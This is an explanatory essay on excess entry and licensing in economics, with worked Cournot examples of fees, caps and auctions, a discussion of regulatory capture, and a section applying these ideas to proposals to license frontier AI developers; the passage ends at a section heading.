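# Entry restriction and licensing as remedies for excess entry, and the problem of regulatory capture

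## Free entry, licenses and capture: the terms of the dispute

In economics, entry is the arrival of a new firm in a market. Entry is free when any firm that expects to cover its costs may join, and firms then keep arriving until the next one would lose money. Governments restrict entry in many trades. A physician may not practice without a license, and a New York taxi may not pick up passengers on the street without a medallion on its hood. More generally, a license is official permission that a firm needs to operate or to release a product.

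Economists disagree about what rules that restrict entry accomplish. In one line of theory, free entry can bring too many firms into a market, so a fee or a limit on licenses could leave society better off. In another, entry controls tend to serve the firms already in the market, or the officials who issue the permits, at the public's expense. Both could be true of the same market, which might have too many firms and a government that would make matters worse by choosing among them. In recent years the argument has extended to artificial intelligence, where some people want to require licenses for the companies that build the most capable systems.

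### Why free entry can bring too many firms

The usual case for free entry is that a firm that overcharges or serves its customers badly attracts a rival, which pushes prices down. The government doesn't have to know how many bakeries a town needs, because profits draw firms in and losses drive them out. Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, observed that many economists continued to presume that free entry is desirable after several theorists had found exceptions, in part because the forces behind the exceptions "remain somewhat mysterious." They set out to explain those forces.

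The explanation is that an entrant counts business taken from rivals as part of its own gain. Suppose that a new pharmacy in a small town would take in $100,000 a year above the cost of the goods it sells, and that setting up, spread over the life of the business, would cost $90,000 a year. The owner expects a profit of $10,000 a year and opens. But suppose $80,000 of the $100,000 comes from people who used to buy the same goods at the same prices from the town's other pharmacies. Then only $20,000 is new, and it cost $90,000 to produce. Unless shorter walks and a wider choice are worth at least $70,000 a year to customers, the town as a whole is worse off, even though the owner makes a profit.

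Economists call the $80,000 business stealing, the part of an entrant's sales that comes from existing firms rather than new demand. The cost of setting up is the entry cost, which is fixed and which a firm must sink before it can sell anything. Excess entry occurs when free entry brings in more firms than would maximize total welfare (customers' gains plus firms' profits), given how firms behave once they are in the market.

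Business stealing does harm only if prices exceed the cost of producing one more unit, as they do where a few firms have some power over price. Otherwise, a rival loses no profit when it loses a sale. Entry also has to cost something. Mankiw and Whinston showed that the welfare loss from having the wrong number of firms shrinks toward zero as the entry cost does, provided that firms lose their power over price as their numbers grow. Variety has the opposite effect to business stealing, because an entrant with a distinctive product gives customers benefits that it cannot fully charge for, and a market may therefore end up with too few firms. Which effect is larger depends on the industry and has to be measured. *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting* was one of the first attempts to do so, using data on listening and advertising prices in 135 American metropolitan areas.

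Where business stealing leads to excess entry, the entrant ignores a cost that it imposes on others. The government can remedy this by making entry more expensive, for instance through a license fee.

### Four ways to control entry

The mildest control is registration, which requires a firm to tell the authorities that it exists. A café in the English district of Blaby needs no license, but its owner must register with the council at least 28 days before opening. This lets the council know whom to inspect but does little to restrict entry. Blaby District Council's *Register a Food Business* states that registration is free and that the council cannot refuse it, although an owner who fails to register risks a fine or up to two years in prison.

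A standard is more demanding, because the applicant has to show something, such as training or a safe design. Anyone who shows it gets in, as in medical licensing. The National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022) distinguishes a license, which reserves both the title and the work to those who qualify, from a certification, which reserves only the title. The names of actual permits don't reliably follow this distinction. An American "certified nurse aide" cannot do the job in a federally regulated nursing home without the certificate, so the certificate is really a license. Any scheme that its sponsors describe as voluntary may likewise be compulsory in practice.

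A town controls entry by fee if it lets anyone who pays $2,000 a year park a food truck in the square. Owners will enter if they expect to earn more than the fee and stay out otherwise. Fees are attractive because no official needs to judge who deserves a place. The libertarian treatise *Power and Market* makes the standard complaint against them, that a heavy fee shuts out competitors with little capital. To an applicant, the expense of meeting a standard feels much like a fee, but a fee goes to the public treasury, while compliance uses up labor and equipment.

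Finally, a numerical cap fixes the number of licenses, whatever the merits of the next applicant. New York City's yellow taxis are the standard example. The law allows 13,587 of them, according to the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission (2026), and each must carry a medallion. The city council set almost the same number in the late 1930s, when, according to City Limits, nobody expected a medallion to be worth more than the ten-dollar license fee. The average price of a medallion was $5,000 by 1950 and reached about $1.3 million in 2014 before it fell.

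### Rent and capture

The price of a medallion measures rent, which is profit above what it takes to keep a firm in the market. Here the rent comes from the absence of rivals. A buyer would pay $1.3 million only if they expected the city to keep refusing other drivers, and would then have a strong reason to oppose any increase in the number of taxis. Lobbying against such an increase, like any other use of resources to win or keep a rent, is called rent-seeking.

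*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) gives the fullest definition of regulatory capture. It defines regulation as captured when the regulated industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns the law or its application away from the public interest and toward its own interest. The public interest theory, by contrast, holds that regulation arises to correct market failures. On the tollbooth view, entry rules chiefly benefit politicians and officials, who can collect money or favors in return for permission.

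Entry control attracts the most suspicion of capture, partly because existing firms keep the gains from it, whereas a cash subsidy attracts new firms that claim a share. Stigler (1971) therefore predicted, in *The theory of economic regulation*, that every industry with enough political power "will seek to control entry." The losers are hard to organize because each customer pays only a little more and many of the firms that would have entered do not yet exist. A rule that shelters incumbents can also look identical on paper to one that protects the public, since both turn away applicants who fail some test.

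Capture can be partial. Carpenter and Moss call it strong when the public would do better with no regulation, or with a wholly new law and agency, and weak when industry influence has reduced the benefits of a rule without eliminating them. They expect weak capture to be common. They also describe a "corrosive" form, in which firms get rules loosened or left unenforced. An industry can therefore profit from the capture of safety licensing either by making the license hard for newcomers to get or by making it easy for incumbents to keep, and evidence against one is not evidence against the other.

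### Two reasons for a license

People may favor licensing because of either of two problems, which are often conflated. One is duplication, in which too many firms each pay the same fixed cost to serve much the same customers. The other is safety, because some firms or products would injure people who cannot protect themselves.

American certificate-of-need laws began largely as a response to duplication in health care. In the states that have them, a company that wants to open a hospital or add beds must first prove to regulators that the service is needed, according to *Certificate of Need* by Mitchell, a critic of these laws. Even a perfectly safe hospital could fail this test. A review of the research, *How Do Certificate-of-Need Laws Affect Hospitals?*, says the original aims were to restrain health care costs and "wasteful redundancies"; opponents reply that the laws stifle competition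 and so raise costs. Occupational licensing is mostly meant to protect consumers. The National Governors Association gives consumers' health and safety, together with adequate quality, as the main rationale for licensing. It cites guidance from Nebraska that a license suits work that could do serious harm, cannot be closely supervised, and has a scope the law can define clearly.

Duplication and poor safety call for different remedies. A fee or a cap on the number of firms can reduce duplication even when every firm is competent. Limiting the number does not make the remaining firms careful, so a safety problem calls for a safety standard instead. Such a standard will usually also reduce the number of firms, because meeting it costs money. That reduction is a further benefit in a market with excess entry, but if the market already has too few firms, the gain in safety has to be large enough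 to outweigh the harm from losing more.

Proposals to license AI developers rest almost entirely on safety. In November 2026, *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) reviewed the ideas then circulating in the United States, including pauses in self-improving AI, secure training environments, independent testing and mandatory insurance. Lorica is wary of new regulation and doubted several of these ideas, but all of them concern harm and who is responsible for it. None is meant to spare the industry duplicated costs. Models of excess entry therefore cannot justify these proposals on the grounds their supporters give, but they can help estimate how much a safety license would cost or save by reducing the number of developers.

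### Frontier developers and the present dispute

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System for Frontier AI Models* (Center for American Progress, 2026) places OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly in the lead, with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek also building frontier models. The group is small because entry is expensive. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) counts five to ten such firms in the United States and estimates that a frontier system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

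A law needs a sharper line than "near the highest level," and lawmakers have often used a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a model or its developer falls under the rule. A California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024 set the threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan think compute is a poor proxy for danger. Computing gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold covers more and more ordinary models over time. It can also miss capable ones. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in the month of the veto, outdid many frontier models at coding and mathematics and almost certainly fell below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather have the rule identify companies, for example by their yearly spending on AI research. The choice affects entry because a spending test exempts a small newcomer until it has grown large.

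A developer can be regulated without needing a license. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier developers, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A mandatory test is not necessarily a license either. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a proposed federal framework, noted that it would require a government evaluation before each release but would not let the evaluator block the release, and would let the developer go ahead if the evaluation ran past its deadline. A test becomes a license when the evaluator can refuse the release. According to a paper from the Hoover Institution (2026), only some of the current proposals include this power, known as release approval.

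The current dispute is over whether the United States now in effect requires government approval for AI model releases, though it has passed no law to that effect. An executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary scheme and disclaimed any mandatory licensing, but Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* reports that within weeks the government had used it to shape the release of two of the most powerful models. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to replace this arrangement with public rules and court review, while the Cato Institute (2026) objects to government vetting in any form and expects it to end in capture.

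Concern about capture predates the order. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and other developers had earlier called for a licensing agency, and *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), a Brookings commentary, judged the idea impractical and anti-competitive. An incumbent's support for a license is a reason to examine the proposal closely, but it does not prove that the company is seeking capture, since a company that sincerely feared its own technology would ask for the same thing.

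### What each kind of evidence can prove

Much of the disagreement on these questions arises because people use one kind of evidence to support claims that need another kind. A formal model proves that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that a particular market satisfies them. An investigator can still use a good model to decide what to check, such as whether sales per firm fall as firms enter and whether price exceeds the cost of producing one more unit.

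Statistical comparisons across states or countries show what accompanies strict entry rules. But places with strict rules also differ in many other ways, and because nearly every regulation benefits somebody, finding winners does not show that a law was meant to help them. Carpenter and Moss object in particular to inferring a law's purpose from its effects, a habit they trace to Stigler. Natural experiments, in which a government changes one rule in one place but not in comparable places, come closer to isolating a cause. The result holds only for that trade and that change, so applying it to AI takes a further argument.

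Case histories can reveal motives and mechanisms that statistics cannot, but it is easy to choose the vivid ones. Carpenter and Moss cite an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president to put up with the new Interstate Commerce Commission, because such a body would come to take the railroads' view. The letter shows only that one interested observer predicted capture, though scholars have cited it ever since as proof of capture.

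The evidence for AI is thinner because there is no long record to consult. The text of a bill shows who could refuse permission and on what grounds, but not whether officials would have the staff to use that power. Observed practice is better evidence of that, though so far it covers only a few releases within a single year, some of them under rules the government has not published. Studies of lobbying document what companies asked for. They do not by themselves show that the companies got it, or that the public lost when they did.

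Carpenter and Moss want anyone who alleges capture to give an account of the public interest that is specific enough to be wrong, and to show that policy shifted away from that interest and toward the industry, and that deliberate action by the industry plausibly caused some of the shift. They accept that this demanding standard will miss some real capture. They think the regulation of American airlines before the late 1970s probably comes closest to meeting it, but even there they find the industry's part hard to prove.

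## Formal models of excess entry and the gain from restricting it

The earlier example did not explain why the new pharmacy took 80 percent of its income from rivals. In a formal model, economists derive the amount of business stealing from how firms compete, and they can then calculate the best number of firms.

In Mankiw and Whinston's model, each of a large pool of identical firms first decides whether to pay the same entry cost and enter. Those that enter then compete. The model does not specify how they compete. It assumes only that total output rises and output per firm falls as more firms enter, and that the price exceeds the cost of producing one more unit. The fall in output per firm is called business stealing. Because these are all outcomes, an investigator could look for them in a real industry without knowing much about the firms' strategies.

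The model compares free entry with the choice of a planner, an imaginary official who wants to maximize total welfare. The planner decides how many firms enter but cannot set their prices. Economists call this a "second-best" problem because a planner who also controlled prices could do better. This limit on the planner is realistic. If a few large firms each decide independently not to start a price war, they break no law, so a government often cannot make them charge less.

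When one more firm enters, welfare changes by

entrant's profit − number of firms × (price − unit cost) × fall in output per firm

where unit cost means the cost of producing one more unit. (The formula treats the number of firms as if it could rise by a fraction.) The entrant considers only its profit. The rest of the formula is the value that disappears when the other firms cut back, since each unit they no longer sell was worth its price to somebody and cost less than that to make. Under free entry, firms keep arriving until the profit is zero. At that point only the loss remains, so the last firm to enter has lowered welfare, and the best number of firms is smaller.

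Other economists reached similar results at about the same time. Von Weizsäcker's *A Welfare Analysis of Barriers to Entry* (1980) presents two models, one with economies of scale and one in which established firms enjoy customers' goodwill. In both, giving incumbents more protection from entrants could raise welfare, though he claimed this only for some plausible values of the costs and preferences. Suzumura and Kiyono's *Entry Barriers and Economic Welfare* (1987) compares free entry with two kinds of government, one that can force firms to price at marginal cost and one that can only limit their number, and finds that free entry produces too many firms by either comparison.

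### The market example

In this section's market example, the price is 100 minus total output. Each unit costs 20 to make, and each firm pays an entry cost of 100. The firms sell identical goods, and each chooses how much to produce, taking the others' output as given. Economists call this Cournot competition.

If a firm's rivals together produce R and it produces q, it earns 80 − R − q on each unit, and its profit is highest when q is half of 80 − R. With N identical firms, each therefore produces 80/(N + 1) units. The price exceeds the unit cost by the same amount, so each firm earns 6,400/(N + 1)² before paying its entry cost. With seven firms, each earns 100, which covers the entry cost. With eight, each would earn about 79, which does not, so seven firms enter when entry is free.

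The market would yield a gain of at most 3,200, if everyone who valued the good at more than 20 could buy it at 20 and there were no entry costs. With N firms, welfare falls short of this by 3,200/(N + 1)² because the price is above 20, and by 100N because of entry costs. Adding firms reduces the first loss and increases the second. Their sum is smallest when (N + 1)³ = 64, so the best number of firms is three.

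| Firms | Output per firm | Price | Customers' gain | Firms' total profit | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 60 | 800 | 1,500 | 2,300 |
| 2 | 26.7 | 46.7 | 1,422 | 1,222 | 2,644 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 1,800 | 900 | 2,700 |
| 7 | 10 | 30 | 2,450 | 0 | 2,450 |

The fourth firm is the first whose entry would make society worse off. It would produce 16 units, but the three incumbents would each cut their output from 20 to 16, so customers would get only 4 more units in total. Ellison's MIT lecture slides, *Entry*, give the general rule that in markets like this one, only 1/N of the Nth firm's output is new. Customers value the 4 extra units at 38 each on average. Their total value is 72 more than they cost to make, which does not cover the entry cost of 100. The firm would enter anyway because it would make a profit of 156.

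The excess can be much larger than this. According to Mankiw and Whinston, free entry in a market of this kind brings in 13 firms where 5 would be best, and 26 where 8 would be best. They warn that the number of excess firms is a poor measure of the harm. The loss in the market example is 250, or 7.8 percent of the 3,200 that the market could yield, but in the market with 26 firms it is only 3.8 percent. If the entry cost in the market example were 1 instead of 100, 79 firms would enter where 18 would be best, but the loss would be only about 53.

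Limiting the number of firms also leaves most of the problem unsolved. A single firm required to charge 20 would produce welfare of 3,100, although somebody would have to pay its entry cost. Welfare under free entry is 650 lower, and going from seven firms to three recovers 250 of that. Ellison calls the single-firm ideal unrealistic without price regulation, but a government might get closer to it by attaching conditions to entry. *Excess Entry, Entry Regulation, and Entrant's Incentive* argues this for a market with one incumbent, where an applicant would promise to produce more than it otherwise would to get a permit, as long as entry was still profitable. In the market example, a second firm required to produce 70 units would still make a profit of 250. The incumbent would cut its output to 5 units, the price would drop to 25, and welfare would be about 2,988, which is higher than with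 any number of firms choosing their own output. However, the incumbent would no longer cover its entry cost and might not have entered if it had expected this.

### Who gains and who loses

Going from seven firms to three raises the price from 30 to 40. Customers lose 650 and firms gain 900, for a net gain of 250. This is the 400 that society saves on four entry costs, minus the 150 it loses because firms produce 10 fewer units. Of the customers' loss, 600 is a transfer to the three firms, because customers pay 10 more for each of the 60 units they still buy.

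Total welfare counts a dollar of profit the same as a dollar of benefit to customers, so people who care more about customers may reasonably reject the restriction. In the market example, the restriction is worthwhile only if a dollar of profit counts for at least 72 cents of benefit to customers, and someone who gives profit no weight will always want more firms. A cap would leave the 900 in profit with the three firms, while a fee of 300 each would collect it for the public. If the firms keep it and use up more than 250 of it on rent-seeking, total welfare is lower than it would have been with seven firms.

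The calculation also assumes that the government acts before the firms have paid to enter. If seven firms are already operating and can't recover any of their entry costs, closing four of them saves nothing, but customers lose the 10 units, so welfare falls by 150. Closing them would raise welfare only if each could recover more than 37.5 of its entry cost of 100, for example by selling equipment. *Free Exit And Social Inefficiency* extends Mankiw and Whinston's model to markets where demand may turn out high or low and firms can recover part of their fixed costs. When demand is low, too few firms may leave, because a firm that stays doesn't count the sales its rivals would gain if it left. Too many firms enter for much the same reason.

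Mankiw and Whinston also conclude that removing existing barriers to entry in a market like this one could lower welfare. But a particular barrier may not be useful, since it could leave one firm where three would be best.

### How the result depends on competition

The planner in these models takes the firms' behavior as given, and the gain from restricting entry varies greatly with that behavior. Suppose the firms in the market example form a cartel and hold the price at 60, however many of them there are. Together they earn 1,600 before entry costs, so sixteen firms enter and spend all of it on entry. Welfare is 800, compared with 2,300 with only one firm. Restricting entry to one firm would therefore raise welfare by 1,500 without hurting customers, because the price would be 60 either way. Mankiw and Whinston compare this waste to rent-seeking. Where a government can break up the cartel,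 however, doing so would help customers as well.

When price competition is fierce, free entry brings in too few firms instead of too many. If two firms sell identical goods and undercut each other until the price is 20, neither can cover its entry cost. A second firm foresees this and stays out, leaving a monopoly that charges 60. Welfare is 2,300, but it would be 3,000 with two firms, because the gain from the lower price far exceeds the second firm's entry cost. The loss of 700 from having one firm too few is almost three times the loss from having four too many in the market example.

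Free entry can produce too few firms because firms come in whole numbers. Mankiw and Whinston proved that, under their conditions, it never falls short of the number that maximizes welfare by more than one firm. A shortfall of one matters little in a market with twenty firms but much more in a market with one or two, where a missing firm may mean a monopoly.

Restricting entry may also change how the remaining firms behave. In *Entry games and free entry equilibria*, Polo considers firms that compete repeatedly and return to ordinary competition for good if anyone breaks a collusive agreement. Collusion lasts only if firms care enough about future profits. In a market like the one in the example, seven firms can hold the price at the monopoly level only if a dollar of profit in the next period is worth at least 70 cents to them now. For three firms, 57 cents is enough. Firms that value it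 at 60 cents could therefore sustain the monopoly price after the restriction but not before. If they did, welfare would be 2,100, which is 350 less than under free entry. A government that limits entry therefore needs to watch for collusion, or the restriction could do more harm than the excess entry.

### Product variety

So far the firms have all sold the same product. When products differ, the formula gains a positive term for the benefit of variety that an entrant can't charge for, and entry is excessive only if business stealing outweighs that benefit.

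Models differ on whether the benefit of variety outweighs business stealing. Mankiw and Whinston cite an earlier model by Michael Spence in which it always does, so too few firms enter. They also report that other economists kept Spence's description of customers' tastes but changed how firms respond to one another, and found cases in which too many firms enter. Mankiw and Whinston changed the description of tastes instead and found a case in which business stealing always outweighs the benefit of variety.

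Ellison analyzes a standard model in which shops are evenly spaced around a circle and customers pay more to travel farther. Exactly twice as many shops enter as would be best. Every customer always buys one unit, so a new shop takes all its sales from other shops, and its only benefit is shorter trips. *Does the Excess Entry Theorem Hold in a Differentiated Oligopoly?* uses another common model of demand and finds that too many firms enter, however similar or different their products are.

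Economists choose these descriptions of demand partly because they are easy to work with, and the choice can determine a model's conclusion before anyone looks at a market. An investigator studying a real industry needs to know how much of a new product's sales are taken from existing products and how much customers value the differences between them.

### Other reasons for too few firms

In *Review of Competition, Commitment, and Welfare by Kotaro Suzumura*, Rasmusen (1996) described the theory of markets with few firms as "full of special cases and ungeneralizable results." Models of entry fit that description fairly well, and several of the special cases matter for policy because they reverse the argument for restricting entry.

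Entry sometimes leads rivals to produce more, and Amir and Lambson (2000), in *On the Effects of Entry in Cournot Markets*, showed that this can happen even under Cournot competition. For example, suppose that a 1 percent increase in price always reduces sales by 2 percent. A monopolist holds output down to keep the price high. When a second firm enters, holding back becomes less profitable, and the first firm raises its output by an eighth. A third firm would make both of them cut back. Amir, De Castro and Koutsougeras (2014), in *Free entry versus socially optimal entry*, proved that free entry brings in too few firms whenever entry raises rivals' output in this way. This is because the business-stealing term in the formula becomes a gain, so a firm that just breaks even raises welfare. The paper also confirmed that entry is excessive when it steals business, even if unit costs fall somewhat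 as a firm produces more, and gave an example in which free entry brings in the best number of firms.

Firms may also have to hand over part of their earnings. de Pinto, Goerke and Palermo (2024), in *Business Stealing + Economic Rent = Insufficient Entry?*, surveyed models that predict too few firms despite business stealing and found that most of them rely on such a payment. The payment deters entry by reducing profits, but it uses up no resources because somebody else receives the money. In the market example, suppose a union or a patent holder takes 300 from each firm. Three firms could pay this and break even, so free entry would stop at the best number without government intervention. If the payment were higher, too few firms would enter, and adding a license fee would reduce entry further.

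Investors who own shares in several competitors have another reason to hold back, since a new firm takes profits from companies they already own. *Free entry* (2024) models this situation and notes some evidence that overlapping ownership reduces entry, though not necessarily in every market. The third firm in the market example would make a profit of 300, but it would reduce the two incumbents' profits by 622. Investors who owned half of both incumbents would lose 311 and so would not start it, even though it would raise welfare by 56. (This assumes that common ownership doesn't also lead the firms to compete less.)

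Whether entry is excessive also depends on differences between firms. Mukherjee (2010), in *Social efficiency of entry with market leaders*, finds that entry may be excessive or insufficient when one firm commits to its output before the others. *Transparency and Control in Platforms for Networked Markets* (2019) points out that an entrant with high costs may lower welfare by taking sales from more efficient firms. Suppose that three firms in the market example are already producing and a fourth, with a unit cost of 35, can enter for free. It produces 4 units, each of the others produces 1 fewer, and total output rises by 1. The additional unit is worth about 40 to customers, but total production costs rise by 80. Welfare therefore falls even though entry is free, which is an exception to the rule that entry must be costly to be excessive.

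Entry is still excessive in some later models that allow for technological progress. In *Symmetric Cournot Oligopoly and Economic Welfare*, Okuno-Fujiwara and Suzumura add a stage in which firms invest in research to lower their costs before choosing output, and they still find excess entry. *Entry, Exit, and Technological Progress in Markov-Perfect Duopoly* (2026) follows markets over time, with at most two firms in each. Its planner lets in a second firm only when the market is much larger than it would need to be for a second firm to enter under free entry. In medium-sized markets, firms also end up with substantially lower production costs under the planner than under free entry.

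### Benefits and harms to outsiders

The calculations above count only the effects on customers and firms. An entrant may also benefit outsiders, for instance by publishing research that companies in other industries can use. With seven firms in the market example, the last entrant makes no profit, and the business-stealing term in the formula is 7 × 10 × 1.25 = 87.5. If each entrant also gave outsiders a benefit worth 87.5, the two would cancel, and seven firms would be the best number. If the benefit were more than about 90, eight firms would be better than seven, and the government should subsidize entry instead of restricting it.

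Sometimes the benefit goes to the firms' own industry. Hattori and Yoshikawa study firms that compete while sharing a resource that makes customers willing to pay more, as hotels might share a beach. The result depends on whether the firms commit themselves in advance. In one case free entry may bring in too many firms or too few, and in the other it reliably brings in too many, even if entry costs nothing, and runs the resource down.

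Harm to outsiders strengthens the argument for fewer firms. Suppose that each firm in the market example imposes a harm of about 137 on people who neither buy from it nor own it. The formula then gives an optimum of two firms. Because firms come in whole numbers, any harm between about 56 and 344 per firm gives the same answer. The gain from restricting entry also grows, since going from seven firms to two now raises welfare by about 880, of which 685 is harm avoided. A harm that is small relative to the market can therefore matter far more than the duplicated entry costs.

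The harm from each firm may depend on how many firms there are. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms that replace workers with machines, which reduces demand for what all the firms sell. Each firm bears only a fraction of that loss, and the fraction shrinks as more firms enter, so each has less reason to limit its automation. Excess entry therefore makes the problem worse, but the problem remains even when free entry settles at a smaller number of firms, because each firm still ignores the loss it imposes on the others.

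A limit on the number of firms works best when each firm does a fixed amount of harm by operating. If the harm depends on the industry's total output, the limit accomplishes much less, because the remaining firms expand. In the market example, going from seven firms to two cuts the number of firms by 71 percent but output by only 24 percent.

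## Formal models of fees, caps, auctions and safety licenses

A government that wants three firms instead of seven in the market example could charge for entry, give away three licenses, or auction them. If it knows the market perfectly, all three policies lead to the same price and total welfare. They differ in who keeps the rent and in what goes wrong when the government makes a mistake.

### Fees and caps

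A firm enters only if its profit would cover the fee. With four firms in the market, each makes 156 after paying its entry cost, and with three, each makes 300. Any fee above 156 and up to 300 therefore brings in exactly three firms. The state collects the whole rent of 900 only if the fee is 300. At a fee of 160, it collects 480 and the firms keep 420. If it gives away three licenses instead, the firms keep all 900.

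| Fee (whole numbers) | Firms that enter | Price | Welfare | Revenue at the top of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 30 | 2,450 | 0 |
| 1–30 | 6 | 31.4 | 2,535 | 180 |
| 31–77 | 5 | 33.3 | 2,611 | 385 |
| 78–156 | 4 | 36 | 2,672 | 624 |
| 157–300 | 3 | 40 | 2,700 | 900 |
| 301–611 | 2 | 46.7 | 2,644 | 1,222 |
| 612–1,500 | 1 | 60 | 2,300 | 1,500 |
| Over 1,500 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

Setting the fee slightly wrong does little harm. A fee of 150 lets in a fourth firm and costs society 28, while a fee of 350 keeps out the third firm and costs 56. Large errors do more harm when the fee is too high than when it is too low. Charging nothing costs society 250, while charging 1,000 costs 400. A treasury that sought only revenue would charge 1,500 and create a monopoly.

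To choose the fee, the government has to estimate what the third and fourth firms would earn. To choose a cap, it has to estimate how much another firm would add to welfare. Both estimates depend on demand, costs and how hard firms compete. But if the government misjudges demand, the number of entrants can still adjust under a fee, because firms look at demand before they decide whether to pay. Suppose the government charges 230, near the middle of the range, and demand is higher than it expected, with a price of 120 minus total output. Four firms would then be best, and four enter, whereas a cap would have stopped at three. If the price is instead 80 minus total output, two firms would be best, and two enter, whereas a cap of three would have let in one too many.

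A fee does badly when demand collapses. If the price is 55 minus total output, welfare is highest with one firm, at 359. But that firm would earn only 306, which doesn't cover the entry cost of 100 plus a fee of 230, so nobody enters and the 359 is lost. Under a cap of three, two firms would enter, and welfare would be only 15 below its maximum. Charging the full fee of 300 is also risky in ordinary conditions, because the third firm stays out if the entry cost is 101 instead of 100.

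The resale price of a license doesn't show whether the cap is too tight. In the market example, a license would sell for 300 even at the best number of firms. A high price for a taxi medallion therefore doesn't by itself prove that a city has too few taxis.

### Auctions and private information

If the government auctions licenses, it does not have to guess the fee. In the market example, three licenses would sell for up to 300 each, their value to a firm that expects two rivals. The government still has to decide how many to sell and stop anyone from buying more than one. A buyer who held all three could run a single firm and earn 1,500, so it could outbid three separate firms, which together would pay at most 900.

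Grimm, Riedel and Wolfstetter (2000) warned in *Implementing Efficient Market Structure* that radio spectrum auctions had raised enormous sums without necessarily producing the best market structure. When Germany auctioned ten pairs of mobile phone frequencies in 1999, all four existing operators took part, and the two largest won all ten pairs.

Their own proposal is for markets in which firms would be equally efficient after entry but have different entry costs that only they know. The government asks each firm for its entry cost and issues licenses in order, starting with the lowest, as long as the next firm would add more to the gains of customers and firms than its entry cost. In the market example, the second firm adds 444 before entry costs, the third 156 and the fourth 72.

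Suppose five firms have entry costs of 60, 80, 100, 120 and 140. The third firm qualifies and the fourth doesn't, so the government issues three licenses. Each holder pays the profit it would have made with the highest entry cost that could still have won a license. That cost is 120, because a firm with a higher cost would have lost its place to the fourth firm. Each holder earns 400 before entry costs, so each pays 400 − 120 = 280, and they keep profits of 60, 40 and 20.

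Firms have no reason to lie under this rule, because a firm's answer affects whether it gets a license but not what it pays for one. If the firm with a cost of 120 claimed 90, it would take the place of the firm with a cost of 100, pay 300 and lose 20. Free entry cannot match this result, because a firm that doesn't know its rivals' costs has to enter whenever its own cost is below some fixed level, even though whether it should enter depends on those costs. To calculate the payments, the government still needs to know demand and how firms compete. Grimm and colleagues also assume that firms' entry costs are unrelated to one another and that their unit costs are identical.

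A scheme like this could lose money, because the government would sometimes want to pay a firm to enter. Grimm and colleagues proved that the government never has to pay if and only if every firm after the first earns at least as much before entry costs as it adds to welfare. This gap between private and social gain is also what causes excess entry. In the market example, the second firm earns 711 and adds 444 to welfare. But if two firms would undercut each other until the price was 20, the second would earn nothing and add 800, and the government would have to cover both firms' entry costs. A well-designed scheme therefore raises money where free entry brings in too many firms, and may need subsidies where it brings in too few.

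If other taxes damage the economy, the government has a reason to value license revenue for its own sake. Grimm and colleagues found that it should then issue fewer licenses, and it may also favor a weaker applicant. Suppose it wants only revenue and has one license to sell to two bidders, one with an entry cost between 0 and 1 and the other with an entry cost between 1 and 2. It should choose the second bidder whenever that bidder's cost is less than half a unit above the first bidder's. An outsider could easily mistake this rule for favoritism, but it raises revenue because the threat of losing makes the first bidder pay more.

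Bisceglia, Padilla and colleagues (2024), in *On excessive entry in Bayes‐Cournot oligopoly*, studied firms that choose their output without knowing their rivals' unit costs. In their model, a moderate entry cost raises total welfare and might also benefit customers, because it keeps out the least efficient firms and the rest produce more. The government doesn't have to identify the inefficient firms, since they choose not to enter.

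Yang and Zentefis (2022), in *Market Structure Design*, looked for the best rules when the government cannot observe firms' costs. Each firm proposes a price and gets a license if the price is below a ceiling, which depends on its rivals' prices. The scheme also requires payments between the firms and the government. The government must know the distribution of customers' tastes, but not how firms would otherwise compete. If it doesn't know that distribution, it could admit the firms with the lowest prices. Yang and Zentefis show that the possible loss from this rule is small for goods that customers value little, such as flip phones, but may be large for robotics and other advanced products. The difference arises partly because advanced products have more value to lose, so the rule wouldn't necessarily waste a larger share of that value.

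### Early and later entry

In the market example, all entry happens at one time. In a new industry, however, some firms enter before anyone knows whether it will be profitable, and others wait to find out. *Regulatory Barriers and Entry in Developing Economies* (Bennett and Estrin, 2006) models this for industries new to a country. The early firms pay the full cost of learning how to produce there. Later firms pay less because they can partly copy the early ones.

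Without a fee, too many firms enter early and too many remain later, and a small license fee raises welfare. But one fee can't produce the best number of firms in both periods. Early entrants don't know how profitable the industry will be and later ones do, so the fee that corrects one group's decisions will usually be wrong for the other's. The fee also has no effect on firms that have already paid it. If the industry turns out to be mediocre, some early firms leave, but as many as twice the best number may stay, whatever the fee was. An annual charge could make more of them leave, though the government would then be using two instruments.

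Bennett and Estrin's measure of welfare makes entry look worse than it is. Firms in their model sell at a fixed price and compete for skilled workers, so each entrant drives up wages. The measure includes only firms' profits, so higher wages count as a loss even though workers gain from them. Including the workers' gains would reduce the measured excess entry and might eliminate it, but it would still be difficult to use one fee for two decisions.

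In the model, delay can also distort the effect of a fee. If firms have to pay well before they receive a license, some entrepreneurs buy one speculatively and use it only if the industry does well. Nobody applies after the profits are known, because the speculators can enter sooner and have already paid. If the fee is low enough, the delay may even increase the number of early firms, because they expect less competition from latecomers. Bennett and Estrin suggest that such speculation explains why registered firms greatly outnumber active ones in countries with slow bureaucracies, and they cite evidence from Russia.

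Entry costs may also fall on their own. Liu and Siebert (2021) estimated that the cost of entering the market for a type of computer memory fell by about 2 percent, or $40 million, every quarter. In their simulation, a planner could raise total surplus by protecting an incumbent from rivals for a limited time, because some firms would otherwise enter too early, when entry was still very expensive. The policy depends on the protection ending, and the incumbent will have an incentive to ask for an extension.

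### Incumbents that anticipate the regulator

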